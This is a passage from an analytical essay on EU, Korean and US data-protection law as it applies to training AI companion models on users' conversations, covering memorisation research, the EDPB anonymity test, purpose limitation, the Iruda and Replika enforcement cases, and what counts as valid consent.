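Earlier research found that memorisation rises with the number of times a passage appears in the training data. Developers often repeat passages by splitting a conversation into one training example per turn, each with everything that came before. In a ten-turn booking, the user's first request appears in all ten examples. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the summaries they extracted, shorter ones were repeated more often, which helps explain why longer ones were harder to extract.

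The number of times a name appears in the training data is a poor guide to whether it can be extracted, though. In one of the models that Szep and colleagues tested, repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often names could be extracted. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the models memorised them only when the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was about ten times higher. Szep and colleagues suspect that the text around a name and the name's usefulness for the task matter more than repetition.

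In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the training. They fine-tuned models on student essays containing real names and phone numbers, on invented job applications, and on clinical cases to which they had added invented patient identifiers. To measure memorisation, they ran several membership tests and calculated how often a sensitive detail from the training set scored higher than one from a held-out set, which would happen half the time by chance.

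Memorisation depended heavily on how long training continued. Developers often stop training when a model no longer improves on examples held back from training, a practice called early stopping. When training continued past that point, memorisation kept rising until the model had trained for roughly ten times as long. Smaller training sets and higher learning rates also increased memorisation. Larger models memorised more when training ran too long, but size had no consistent effect with early stopping.

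Early stopping, which ends training once results stop improving, protects unusual details least. In one test, 1% of a training set of 2,000 job applications asked for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the text. The model could learn these 20 numbers only by memorising them, and it did so almost perfectly. It memorised them far better than when it trained on those 20 examples alone, because the ordinary applications kept the overall results improving, so training continued and the model processed the 20 numbers more times.

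A companion's training set is presumably similar, with mostly ordinary talk and an occasional phone number or strange family story. A model that a large provider trains with only one or two passes over millions of conversations should memorise much less than these small experiments suggest. The private copy imagined earlier, which the provider adapts to Mara alone, is the opposite case because it would train on a tiny set that is almost all about her.

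All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show what a reward model, or a model trained on the user's next message, would retain. A reward model returns a score rather than text, so it can't reproduce Mara's story, but membership inference might still work on it.

### Hamburg's case that a model stores no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI), makes the legal argument most favourable to developers, concluding that a language model stores no personal data. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

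A model processes text as tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model's weights record how tokens tend to follow one another in different contexts. On this basis, the HmbBfDI argues that training turns the texts into general patterns and loses the references to particular people.

Under the legal definition, personal data must "relate" to a person. The EU's Court of Justice has found this link, for example, in exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular person or their property. The HmbBfDI argues that fragments such as "ller", and the statistical relationships between them, don't point to anyone.

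The HmbBfDI accepts that people have extracted training data from fine-tuned models, but doubts that this changes the legal position, because a match may be a coincidence and confirming it requires access to the training data. Extraction also takes expertise and money. The Court disregards ways of identifying people that are illegal or would take disproportionate effort, and the HmbBfDI thinks extraction attacks could be either.

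If all this is right, storing a model isn't processing personal data. Mara would have rights over her recordings and over what the agent says, but not over the model. The training would still have to be lawful, but breaking the law in training wouldn't make it unlawful to use the model afterwards.

The point about tokens is accurate, but it would also imply that a text file of Mara's transcript contains no personal data, since the file is also a series of numbers, none of which relates to her individually. The HmbBfDI answers that no key can restore a model's training data in full, as a key can with an encrypted file. That difference is real, but Mara has a complaint even if the model reproduces only the sentence about Jon.

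The experiments also make it hard to argue that weights never link information to a particular person. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gave models only a patient's identifier and asked for the patient's diagnosis. The models assigned a higher probability to the right answer for patients in the training set, which means the weights had learned to associate particular identifiers with particular diagnoses.

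The argument about effort is stronger, particularly for a stranger trying to find one person's story in a model trained on millions. It is weaker for someone who already knows the story, such as Jon, who wouldn't need the training data to recognise himself.

Opinion outside Hamburg is divided. Germany's federal data-protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), said that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, and opened a consultation on the problem. The law firm VISCHER (2024) had proposed a middle position, that a model contains only the few pieces of personal data it has memorised and that retrieving them takes the right prompt. On this view, whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application.

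### The EDPB's anonymity test

Five months after the Hamburg paper, the EDPB rejected any general answer, whether yes or no. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish authority, starts from the premise that information can relate to a person even if a machine has encoded it in a way that hides the connection. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, so authorities have to assess each model separately.

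Some models cannot be considered anonymous because they are designed to provide personal data about people in the training set. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to mimic that voice. If Mara's provider built an avatar that spoke in her voice, the model behind it would contain personal data even if it never revealed what she had said in her conversations.

Any other model counts as anonymous only if it is insignificantly likely both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. The assessment has to cover every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and consider what would happen if the model leaked or someone used it for another purpose. A model that only employees can access may therefore need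 less testing than a public one.

The condition must hold for every person whose data the developer used, which is probably the hardest part of the test to meet. Average results can't show that it does. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models in which an attack did barely better than chance overall but could tell almost perfectly whether certain patients' data had been used in training. A provider could report a similarly low average success rate for attacks even though its model had memorised Jon's phone number.

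The EDPB expects developers to test their models against known attacks, including membership inference and the reproduction of training data. It adds that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. Authorities can also consider how the developer selected and filtered the data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model.

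If an authority can't confirm from the developer's documents that the measures worked, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. That wouldn't prove that the model contains Mara's data, but it means the company can't rely only on the fact that she can't extract it. If the company shows that the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation as such, though it still applies to new conversations with users.

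The EDPB's approach fits the experimental results better than Hamburg's. How much a model retains varies with the data and the training, so a single rule for every language model will be wrong about some of them. But the EDPB's approach leaves uncertainty, because it sets no number for an "insignificant" likelihood, and an exposure of 10 bits can't be converted into a likelihood.

### Who is able to identify Mara

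A passage that a model outputs is personal data only if someone can tell whom it concerns. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed this in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), usually called *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each author's name with a random code that only the Board could match to a person.

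The Court found that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, but that coded data aren't always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which could identify who wrote them. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it couldn't undo the coding or identify the writers by cross-checking the comments with other information. The Board still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, because that duty applied when the Board collected them and depended on whether the Board itself could identify the writers.

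Mara's recordings remain personal data for a provider that can reverse the coding. An outside company that received only the coded transcripts might be in Deloitte's position, if it worked independently and the conversations didn't identify her. Six months of talk about one's family would often identify the speaker.

The case didn't involve a model, and the ruling is harder to apply to one. A company that only downloads the weights could argue that it has no means of identifying Mara. But the Court also held that when a controller makes impersonal data available to people who can identify the person concerned, the data can become personal, and are then indirectly personal for the controller too. A public chatbot is available to almost everyone, including Jon and Mara's colleagues. They would still have to come across the passage, and the chance of that may well be insignificant for most of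 what Mara said.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July 2026, applies the ruling to data in general and bears on several of Hamburg's premises. Under the draft, aggregate data may relate to an individual if some technique can reveal information about that individual. It may matter whether friends, neighbours or criminals, among others, could identify the person. A method of identification normally doesn't count if the law bans it, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that people will break the law. A contractual ban doesn't count as a legal prohibition, so Mara's provider couldn't make its model anonymous by forbidding extraction in its terms of use. The EDPB accepted comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

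Under the EDPB's approach, Mara's private copy of the model would almost certainly be personal data, since the provider made it about her and knows whose it is. The provider would have a reasonable case that the general model was anonymous if it had removed names and numbers, made few training passes over a very large dataset, and tested for rare details as well as averages. A provider that did none of this should treat its model as personal data.

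### Whether memorisation is the right worry

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that researchers have concentrated on memorisation and neglected more immediate dangers. Companies keep conversations for years, and courts can order them to keep conversations that users have deleted. Leaks can expose whole transcripts. Mireshghallah and Li cite more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok that became accessible through public links. Language models can also infer a person's location or other private facts from harmless-looking text, even if that person's data were not in the training set.

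A review of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 found that 92% dealt with either memorisation of training data or cryptographic protection against chat leaks. This supports the review's claim that researchers have neglected inference and leaks through AI agents. It is weaker evidence that they are preoccupied with memorisation, because the 92% includes work on protecting the conversations themselves.

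They are probably right about Mara on the main point. If she could protect only the recordings or the model, she should choose the recordings. Someone who broke into the provider's storage would get six months of her voice recordings, in order and linked to her account. Someone who attacked the model would probably get a sentence at most, and might not know whether it was true.

But training also gives companies a reason to keep recordings. When Anthropic began using consumer chats for training by default in 2025, it extended retention from 30 days to five years for users who didn't opt out. Even if a company deletes the recordings on a fixed date, whatever the weights have retained stays in every copy of the model. Removing it afterwards, known as unlearning, is difficult.

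## Purpose limitation: when improving the agent is a new purpose

Even if Mara's provider could show that its trained model contains nothing about her, it would still have to justify training on her recordings. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, Article 5(1)(b), controllers must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. The rule treats archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics as compatible, subject to safeguards. A company's product development doesn't obviously fit any of these categories.

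If the provider told Mara clearly at the start that it would train on her recordings, training was one of the original purposes, though it still needs a valid legal basis. If the provider told her only that it recorded conversations so that the avatar could reply and remember, training is a new purpose. According to CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), guidance from the French supervisory authority, the provider must then get her consent, rely on a law that authorises the reuse, or show that the new use is compatible with the old one.

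### Testing Mara's recordings for compatibility

Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility: the link between the purposes, the context in which the controller collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for people, and the safeguards. It doesn't specify how much weight each should have.

The link is fairly close if the provider trains the next version of the same companion. CNIL's guidance helps the provider because it treats the intended use of a system as the purpose of both developing and running it, provided the developer knows that use in advance. In *Digi* (2022), a Hungarian internet provider had copied customers' data into a test database after a server fault. The EU's Court of Justice saw a concrete link between correcting errors and serving those customers, since errors could disrupt the service they paid for. But it held that Digi couldn't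 keep the copy longer than the tests required. That reasoning is harder to apply to a trained model, because the provider means to keep it and use it for everyone.

The context counts against the provider. Mara was confiding in an avatar offered for emotional support. To judge what people can reasonably expect, CNIL asks developers to consider their relationship with the person, the privacy settings, and whether a use serves only that person or improves the service overall. Mara would more readily expect the avatar to remember her panic attacks than the company to train on what she said about them. Jon has no relationship with the provider, so he had no reason to expect either.

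The nature of the data is a bigger problem. Information about panic attacks is health data, which is special category data. Information about Jon's debts isn't, but most people would consider it private, and he didn't choose to disclose it.

The likely consequences are small for most users and serious for a few. A contractor might read Mara's account, or the model might repeat a detail to someone who recognises the family. The extraction experiments suggest that such repetition is unlikely if the provider trains carefully on a large dataset, but the provider still has to consider it.

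Safeguards can strengthen the provider's case for reusing the conversations. CNIL gives pseudonymisation as an example, but removing names alone would give little protection when the conversations cover six months of a family's life. The provider could also use text instead of voice, select short excerpts, and leave out conversations about health.

Together, these factors give the provider a reasonable case for training the next version of the companion on short excerpts that contain no names or health details, but a poor case for using the full recordings to train a general model that it sells to other companies.

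### Whether a compatible use needs its own legal basis

Lawyers disagree about whether training that passes this test also needs its own legal basis. Recital 50, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, states that a compatible use requires "no legal basis separate from that which allowed the collection". Read literally, this would allow the provider to rely on the basis it used to collect the data. If it collected Mara's recordings under her contract, the contract would also cover the training, even though the avatar can talk to her without being trained on them.

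The opposing argument is that recitals help interpret a law's articles but can't override them, and that Article 6(1) requires a legal basis for all processing. SAICC accordingly holds that each operation needs a purpose and each purpose needs a legal basis. CNIL seems to agree, since it asks developers to choose a legal basis first and describes the next step's checks on reused data as additional.

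If the contract basis carried over to the training, Mara would have no right to object to it, because the GDPR gives people that right for uses based on legitimate interest but not for uses based on contract. That would be an odd result for a rule meant to limit reuse, and it is a good reason to read the recital narrowly. On one narrow reading, the provider may rely on the same type of legal basis again, but only if the new use meets the conditions for that basis.

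The dispute may have little effect on companies like Luka and Chai, which claim legitimate interest for training anyway.

### What "to improve our services" covers

A provider can avoid the compatibility test by announcing the training before it collects the data. But a phrase such as "to improve our services" probably won't be enough. In 2013, the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague without more detail. In its 2018 transparency guidelines, which the EDPB later endorsed, the Working Party criticised the sentence "We may use your personal data to develop new services" because readers can't tell what the services are or how their data will help develop them.

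CNIL applies the same reasoning to AI. It considers "the development and improvement of an AI system" too broad a purpose for a general-purpose system. The developer should at least state the type of system, such as a large language model or an image generator, and what it will technically be able to do. CNIL also encourages developers to describe the riskiest capabilities they foresee, the functions they have ruled out, and how they will release or sell the system.

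Some developers object that they can't specify a purpose because models may develop abilities nobody planned. CNIL replies that they can adapt the requirement to AI without dropping it. But a developer could apparently meet CNIL's standard just by announcing "a large language model that can converse, summarise and write code", which would tell Mara very little about where her conversations might end up.

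A more useful statement would be: "We use the text of your chats to train the model behind this companion to give better replies. We do not use it for other products." This would cover the next version of Mara's avatar, but not a debt-advice app or a general model that the provider licenses to other companies. The provider would have to run the compatibility test before using her existing recordings for either.

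The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July, apply purpose limitation to personal data that developers collect from the web for training. They don't cover data that an organisation already holds, though they note that data-protection law still applies to it. They therefore don't settle how specific a companion's maker has to be about its purpose.

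The provider might instead try to make training part of its contract with Mara. In *Guidelines 2/2019*, on contracts for online services, the EDPB concludes that a contract is generally not an appropriate legal basis for improving a service or developing new functions within it. CNIL accepts a contract as the basis for AI development only in exceptional cases, where the developer can show that the contract requires the processing. SAICC quotes an EDPB warning that a contract "cannot artificially expand the categories of personal data" a company needs.

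The avatar could answer Mara tonight even if nobody ever trained on her words, and a provider that lets users opt out of training and keep the service has shown that it can perform the contract without training on their data. These facts weaken the argument a provider could make that its customers are paying for a companion that keeps getting better. That argument still has some merit, since a provider whose companion never improved would probably lose customers.

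### Iruda, an avatar built from private messages

The South Korean company Scatter Lab relied on a phrase much like "to improve our services". It ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that collected people's messages from KakaoTalk, a popular messaging service. According to *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021), users of its dating-advice app submitted excerpts of their conversations in exchange for advice.

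From February 2020 to January 2021, Scatter Lab used these messages to develop and run Iruda, an avatar with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Iruda attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes two uses of the messages. Scatter Lab trained its model on about 9.4 billion of them, from some 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database from which Iruda chose its replies, so a stranger could receive a sentence that a real woman had written to her boyfriend.

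Kim reports that Iruda gave out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers. The database of replies contained people's original messages, so it probably explains the leak better than memorisation does. The leak is therefore weak evidence about agents like Mara's, which write new replies.

In a second leak, Scatter Lab shared 1,431 KakaoTalk messages along with AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub from October 2019 to January 2021. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports that the messages contained 22 first names and 34 place names, some as precise as a neighbourhood, as well as people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. The regulator found that this broke the rule against including identifying information in pseudonymised data given to others.

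South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) opened its investigation on 12 January 2021, after users complained about Iruda's racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. On 28 April, it found eight violations and imposed sanctions of 103.3 million won (about $92,900), consisting of a 55.5 million won fine and a 47.8 million won penalty. This was about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages Scatter Lab used. The PIPC also ordered the company to correct its practices.

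Scatter Lab's defence relied on the words "new service development" in the two apps' privacy policies. *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021) explains that the company treated logging in as consent to everything in the policy. The PIPC rejected this defence. It held that users couldn't tell from those words that Scatter Lab would use their private conversations to build and run a chatbot, and that they risked harm they couldn't foresee. It also doubted that they had agreed to a new service that might reveal their conversations to other people. Scatter Lab had therefore used the messages beyond the purpose for which it had collected them.

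The other violations included collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent and processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent. The company also kept the data of people who had closed their accounts, and did not delete or separately store the data of those who had been inactive for more than a year.

The PIPC's chairman said that even the experts had disagreed about the case. One reason may be that, as Park notes, Korean law allows companies to use pseudonymised data to develop new services. Park also points out that conversations are hard to pseudonymise, because it is practically impossible to be sure of finding every identifying detail in free text. Mara's provider would have the same difficulty.

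Scatter Lab later argued in court that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that its training counted as scientific research, which doesn't require consent. On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court rejected both arguments and found that the company had not obtained clear, meaningful consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court awarded the plaintiffs between 100,000 and 400,000 won each. In July, Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that Scatter Lab had appealed.

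The smallest award is almost 600 times what the regulator's sanctions cost the company per affected user. If all 600,000 affected users had received that amount, the company would have owed 60 billion won. The case suggests that private claims could deter this kind of reuse far more than the original sanctions did, but only if enough people sue and the appeal court upholds the award.

A regulator can also order a company to destroy the model itself. PIPC (2025) ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored people's risk of having insufficient funds, because it had been built on personal information provided without their consent.

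Scatter Lab's reuse would very probably have failed the GDPR's compatibility test. People submitted private messages, including ones they had received, to get advice about a relationship, and the company used them to make a character for strangers to talk to. Mara's provider is in a better position if it uses her recordings only to improve the avatar she already uses, but using them to create a new character would be much closer to what Scatter Lab did.

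### Matching each purpose with a legal basis

During the Replika investigation, Luka produced an impact assessment, an internal document analysing the risks of its data processing. Unlike Luka's privacy policy, the assessment separated replying to users from developing the model and gave a legal basis for each.

The Garante found this inadequate. The assessment had no date, so it couldn't show that Luka had chosen its legal bases before 2 February 2023, when the Garante assessed the service. It named legitimate interest as the legal basis for developing the model but didn't work through the three conditions for relying on it. In any case, companies are supposed to inform users through a privacy policy, not an internal assessment. Luka's revised policy of March 2023 still didn't mention model development. Luka filed no defence to the formal charges.

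The Garante relied on EDPB guidance that a company must identify its legal basis at the outset and tell people what it is. Timing also matters for purpose limitation, because a company that can choose its purpose after collecting conversations can describe any reuse as part of the original plan.

A provider that doesn't separate its purposes will also struggle to decide how long to keep the data. Luka told the Garante that it kept chat data long enough to give users a seamless conversation, but gave no specific period for the data it used to develop the model. A provider in that position can't say when it stops needing Mara's recordings for replies and is keeping them only for training.

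By February 2024, Luka had updated its policy to give a legal basis for each processing activity. The Garante acknowledged this but found that the policy was still only in English and still lacked specific information on how long Luka stored data. When it announced the fine in May 2025, the Garante also opened a new investigation into how Luka trains the model. According to its press release, it asked Luka about its risk assessments, the types of data it uses, and any anonymisation or pseudonymisation. This investigation could matter more to other companion makers than the fine, because it could address whether they may train on their users' chats at all. The first decision also faulted Luka for having no age checks, but on training it established only that the company had to disclose what it was doing and the legal basis for it.

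### When the terms change after the conversation

Suppose the provider changes its terms in the seventh month to allow training. Training can then be one of the stated purposes for Mara's later conversations. To train on her earlier recordings, the provider would have to get her consent or show that training is compatible with the purposes it specified when it collected them. Article 13 of the GDPR also requires the provider to tell her about the new purpose before the training starts, but telling her doesn't make the training compatible.

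A provider could avoid much of this problem by applying new terms only to later conversations. Anthropic's 2025 change of terms, for example, covered new and resumed chats. This works less well for a companion. If Mara's avatar keeps everything in one continuous conversation, a rule that covers resumed chats would include all six months of messages as soon as she sent another one.

The United States has no general federal rule of purpose limitation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, looks mainly at what a company led people to believe. In February 2024, its staff warned that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy.

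The FTC had already applied this principle in 2004, when Gateway Learning, the company behind the reading programme *Hooked on Phonics*, settled charges that it had rented out customers' personal information after promising not to. The company had then rewritten its privacy policy to allow the practice and applied the new policy to information it had already collected.

The American and European approaches would often reach the same result, but they differ when the original terms were vague. If Mara's original terms allowed the provider to use her data "to improve our services", the FTC might struggle to identify a broken promise. Its approach therefore gives companies some reason to promise little at the start. Under the same terms, a European authority could still find that the provider had never specified training as a purpose.

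### When a supplier wants its customers' conversations

Suppose Jon discusses his debts with his bank's chatbot, which another company supplies. The bank is the controller and the supplier is its processor. If the supplier trained its own model on the chats without the bank's instructions, Article 28(10) of the GDPR would make the supplier a controller for that training.

The bank can't solve this just by giving permission in its contract with the supplier. It collected Jon's messages to help him with his account, and CNIL requires an organisation to run the compatibility test before passing on data for a different purpose. A general model would also serve the bank's competitors, so the link to Jon's question is weak. He would probably not expect a software company he has never heard of to keep a record of his debts.

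Even if the bank can share the messages, the supplier has to comply with the GDPR in its own right. It must check that the dataset isn't manifestly unlawful, find its own legal basis, and make sure Jon knows about the training. CNIL recommends an agreement between the two companies to make these checks easier.

The supplier has an easier case if it trains a separate model that only the bank will use, because it may then remain a processor. Under CNIL's guidance, the supplier is a processor if the bank decides both the purpose and the techniques, but a controller if the bank only sets a goal and the supplier designs the system. A typical bank presumably buys its chatbot because it doesn't want to design one, so the supplier may have more responsibility than its contract sets out, even with a separate model.

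In the United States, people have challenged similar arrangements under wiretapping law. The plaintiffs in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025) had phoned companies whose customer-service lines used Google's AI software, and argued that Google was listening in without their consent. A federal court in California allowed the case to proceed. It read the state's law as requiring the plaintiffs, at that stage, to allege only that Google was capable of using the calls to train its own models, not that it had. On that reasoning, a supplier's promise not to train on its customers' calls may not protect it if it is still technically able to.

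## Consent: what counts as agreeing to training

A provider that wants to train on Mara's recordings could ask for her consent. The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, and it lets people withdraw consent at any time. If the provider relies on consent to use health data, such as Mara's account of her panic attacks, the consent must also be explicit.

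Suppose the provider is considering four ways to get her agreement:

- a training switch in her settings, which the provider has already turned on
- a pop-up about new terms, with one large "Accept" button and a small training switch that is already on
- a thumbs-up button that releases the whole conversation for training when she likes one reply
- a question from the avatar itself: "Can I learn from our talks, so that I understand you better?"

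Companies have used versions of the switch, the pop-up and the thumbs-up. The spoken request is invented.

### Why silence is not consent

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, people consent by making a statement or taking a clear affirmative action. Recital 32 adds that "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" don't count. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule in *Planet49* (2019), where an online lottery had pre-ticked a box allowing advertising cookies. The Court reasoned that nobody can tell from an untouched box whether the user agreed to it or even noticed it. The same problem arises when a setting that allows training on a user's conversations is on by default.

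*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 211 people who used conversational agents. Only 7% had opted out of training, and many misunderstood what opting out or asking for deletion would do. Some of the other 93% presumably didn't mind, but not opting out doesn't distinguish them from people who never found the setting.

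An opt-out can still be lawful, but the company needs a legal basis other than consent. King and colleagues found that every developer in their study whose policy referred to the GDPR claimed legitimate interest. On that basis, the switch lets users object to training, and leaving it alone isn't meant to signify agreement.

The pop-up requires an action, but Mara would probably press "Accept" to get back to her avatar. Although her click shows that she accepted the terms, it is weak evidence that she agreed to the setting of a switch she never touched. A thumbs-up is just as deliberate, but it only shows she liked the reply.

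A spoken "yes" to a direct question is the clearest of the four. The provider must also be able to prove that she consented, and here it would have a recording. It would still have to be careful about treating an "mm, sure" halfway through a story about Jon as consent, especially because her health data requires explicit consent.

### Consent to one use at a time

Consent must be specific to a purpose. Under Article 7, a company that asks for consent in a document covering other matters must make the request clearly distinguishable from the rest. The pop-up falls short here because one button covers both the new terms and the training. Two separate questions, each with equally prominent "yes" and "no" buttons, would solve the problem.

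Mara's thumbs-up covers too much because she judges one reply and the provider takes the whole conversation, as under OpenAI's rule described earlier. Mireshghallah and Li report that in 2025 Anthropic's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also released conversations for training, even if the user had opted out, and that Anthropic could keep the feedback for up to ten years. Some services treated a user's choice between two replies in the same way. A message such as "This will send us the whole chat for training", with a chance to cancel, would bring the thumbs-up closer to consent.

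The avatar's question describes memory better than training, although it sounds specific. Mara might happily let the avatar remember what sets off her panic attacks, then discover that she had also agreed to help train a model for everyone.

OpenAI's switch is clearer than the phrase "to improve our services", because the text below it explains that OpenAI will use the person's content to train its models. King and colleagues quote the switch's label as "Improve the model for everyone" and object that this wording is meant to make people feel guilty about refusing. They have a point, since the text mentions a benefit to everyone and no risk to the user.

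### Whether anyone can be informed about training

For consent to be informed, people need to know at least who the controller is and what it will use their data for. Companies usually put this information in a privacy policy. Tao and colleagues collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents, covering 11 AI providers in five countries up to August 2025. The policies averaged 3,346 words, compared with 2,178 for general software policies in 2019. Half of the 2025 policies had a reading level above US grade 15.7, which corresponds to the last years of a university degree.

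About 75% of the sentences in the 2025 policies contained a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes", only slightly more than the 72% that earlier researchers found for general software in 2021. Such words are sometimes accurate. Because the study compared the 2025 policies with older ones, it doesn't show that AI companies write worse policies than other companies do today.

The policies also change, so someone who read one carefully could be wrong about it a few months later. Mistral, a French developer, promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to de-identify data before training on it, but deleted the promise in May 2025. OpenAI removed the word "may" from a sentence about aggregating data in its European policy, then put it back.

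Better writing could fix much of this, but not the more basic problem that the provider can't fully describe the risk. King and colleagues point out that it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of any one piece of training data, which makes the risk of including it hard to estimate. The provider can't tell Mara how likely its model is to repeat something about her, or what new extraction methods will be able to recover from the model in five years.

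The reply to this objection is that people often make informed decisions about uncertain risks. A patient can agree to an operation without understanding anaesthesia, provided that the surgeon explains the main risks and admits what is unknown. Mara could likewise decide on the basis of a short notice:

"We'd like to use the text of your chats to train the model that answers all our users. Our staff may read parts of them. We keep them for two years. The model is unlikely to repeat what you said, but we can't rule it out, and we may not be able to remove it completely. If you say no, your companion will work exactly as before."

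This seems good enough for conversations Mara has already had. It works less well for future ones, because she would be agreeing before she knows what she will say. The provider could ask her again every few months, or let her exclude a conversation as soon as it ends.

In 2025, OpenAI and Google offered temporary chats, a related feature, in their chatbots. Neither company used these chats for training, and OpenAI deleted them after 30 days and Google after three. The lack of memory would often be a drawback for a companion's users, because the companion usually wouldn't remember a temporary chat. Mara, for example, may want the avatar to remember the same conversations she least wants in a training set.

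### Whether a user can refuse freely

Consent is freely given only if people can refuse or withdraw it without being worse off. Authorities must give particular weight to whether a company makes its service conditional on consent to data processing the service doesn't need. The avatar can talk to Mara without being trained on her words, so a provider that would shut her out for refusing would have trouble showing that she had consented freely.

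Smaller penalties for refusing training count too. According to Mireshghallah and Li, ChatGPT users could once refuse training only by giving up their chat history, until OpenAI separated the two controls in April 2024. For a companion, the equivalent would be an avatar that loses its memory of any user who refuses. Few people who had talked to it for six months would accept that loss.

Providers can also charge for privacy. According to Tao and colleagues, Mistral's policy allowed training on conversations from its free tier but not from its paid one. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that a company may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent service to people who refuse consent. Mireshghallah and Li object that people who can't afford a subscription then have to accept training to use the service. This is a serious objection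 to fees in general, but it applies less to ChatGPT in 2025, because Plus subscribers had the same default as free users and only business customers were automatically excluded from training.

### When the user is attached to the avatar

A companion raises a harder problem, because Mara may find it difficult to refuse the avatar even if she loses nothing by refusing. She has confided in it for six months, it asks in a voice she trusts, and the stated reason is that it wants to understand her, so saying no may feel unkind.

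The provider also controls everything the avatar says. It could have the avatar ask just after comforting her, sound disappointed when she refuses, and ask again the next evening. It could also test which wording gets the most agreement, as Meta tests which model gets the most engagement. In the experiment described earlier, chatbots built to extract personal information got it from nearly everyone, which suggests people find it hard to refuse a request in conversation. On this view, consent given to a companion reflects how well the provider designed the request.

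The opposing argument is that adults often make valid decisions under the influence of affection, such as when they lend money to friends or sign contracts with their spouses. On this view, it would be patronising to tell Mara that she can't decide what happens to her own words because she likes the product.

The argument against free consent may also rule out too much. If attachment made her consent to training invalid, it would presumably also invalidate her consent to the companion using her health data to reply to her. Few of the GDPR's other exceptions for health data would fit an ordinary companion app, so the provider might have no lawful way to let her talk about her panic attacks at all. She would then lose conversations she values as a result of being protected from training.

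But Mara benefits immediately from a reply and can judge for herself whether she wants it, while training mainly benefits the company and future users. The avatar's influence is therefore more likely to determine whether she agrees to training. This is a good reason to be stricter about how a provider asks for training data, without treating attached users as incapable of agreeing.

The provider could ask on a plain screen, in the company's name and without the avatar. It could avoid asking during or just after an emotional conversation, accept the first refusal, and make sure the avatar never mentions the answer. Under these conditions, Mara's consent could reasonably count as free. Her consent to the spoken request in the invented case probably wouldn't, even though that answer would be the least ambiguous of the four.

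The right time to ask is less obvious. When Mara signs up, she isn't attached to the avatar, but she doesn't know that she will tell it about Jon's debts. After six months, she knows what is in the recordings but may find it harder to refuse. The best compromise is probably to leave training off at first, ask later on the plain screen, and show her some of the passages the provider wants to use.

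Researchers could settle part of this dispute by randomly assigning users to receive the consent request from the avatar or on a plain screen, then asking them a week later whether they still agreed. A large gap between the groups would be strong evidence that the avatar had influenced the decision.

### Withdrawing consent

Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the company must tell people before they agree that they can withdraw. If Mara can agree by saying "yes" to the avatar, she should be able to stop the training by telling the avatar to stop, without having to fill in a web form.

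Users can easily withdraw consent given through a settings switch if they can find the switch. Mireshghallah and Li complain that Gemini's users had to go to a separate Google page and pick out the right control among those for dozens of other services. Consent given through a thumbs-up is a clearer problem because, by their account, people who had sent Anthropic feedback couldn't take the conversation back.

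Withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful, and what it requires of a company that has already trained its model is a separate problem.

### What six US developers did in 2025

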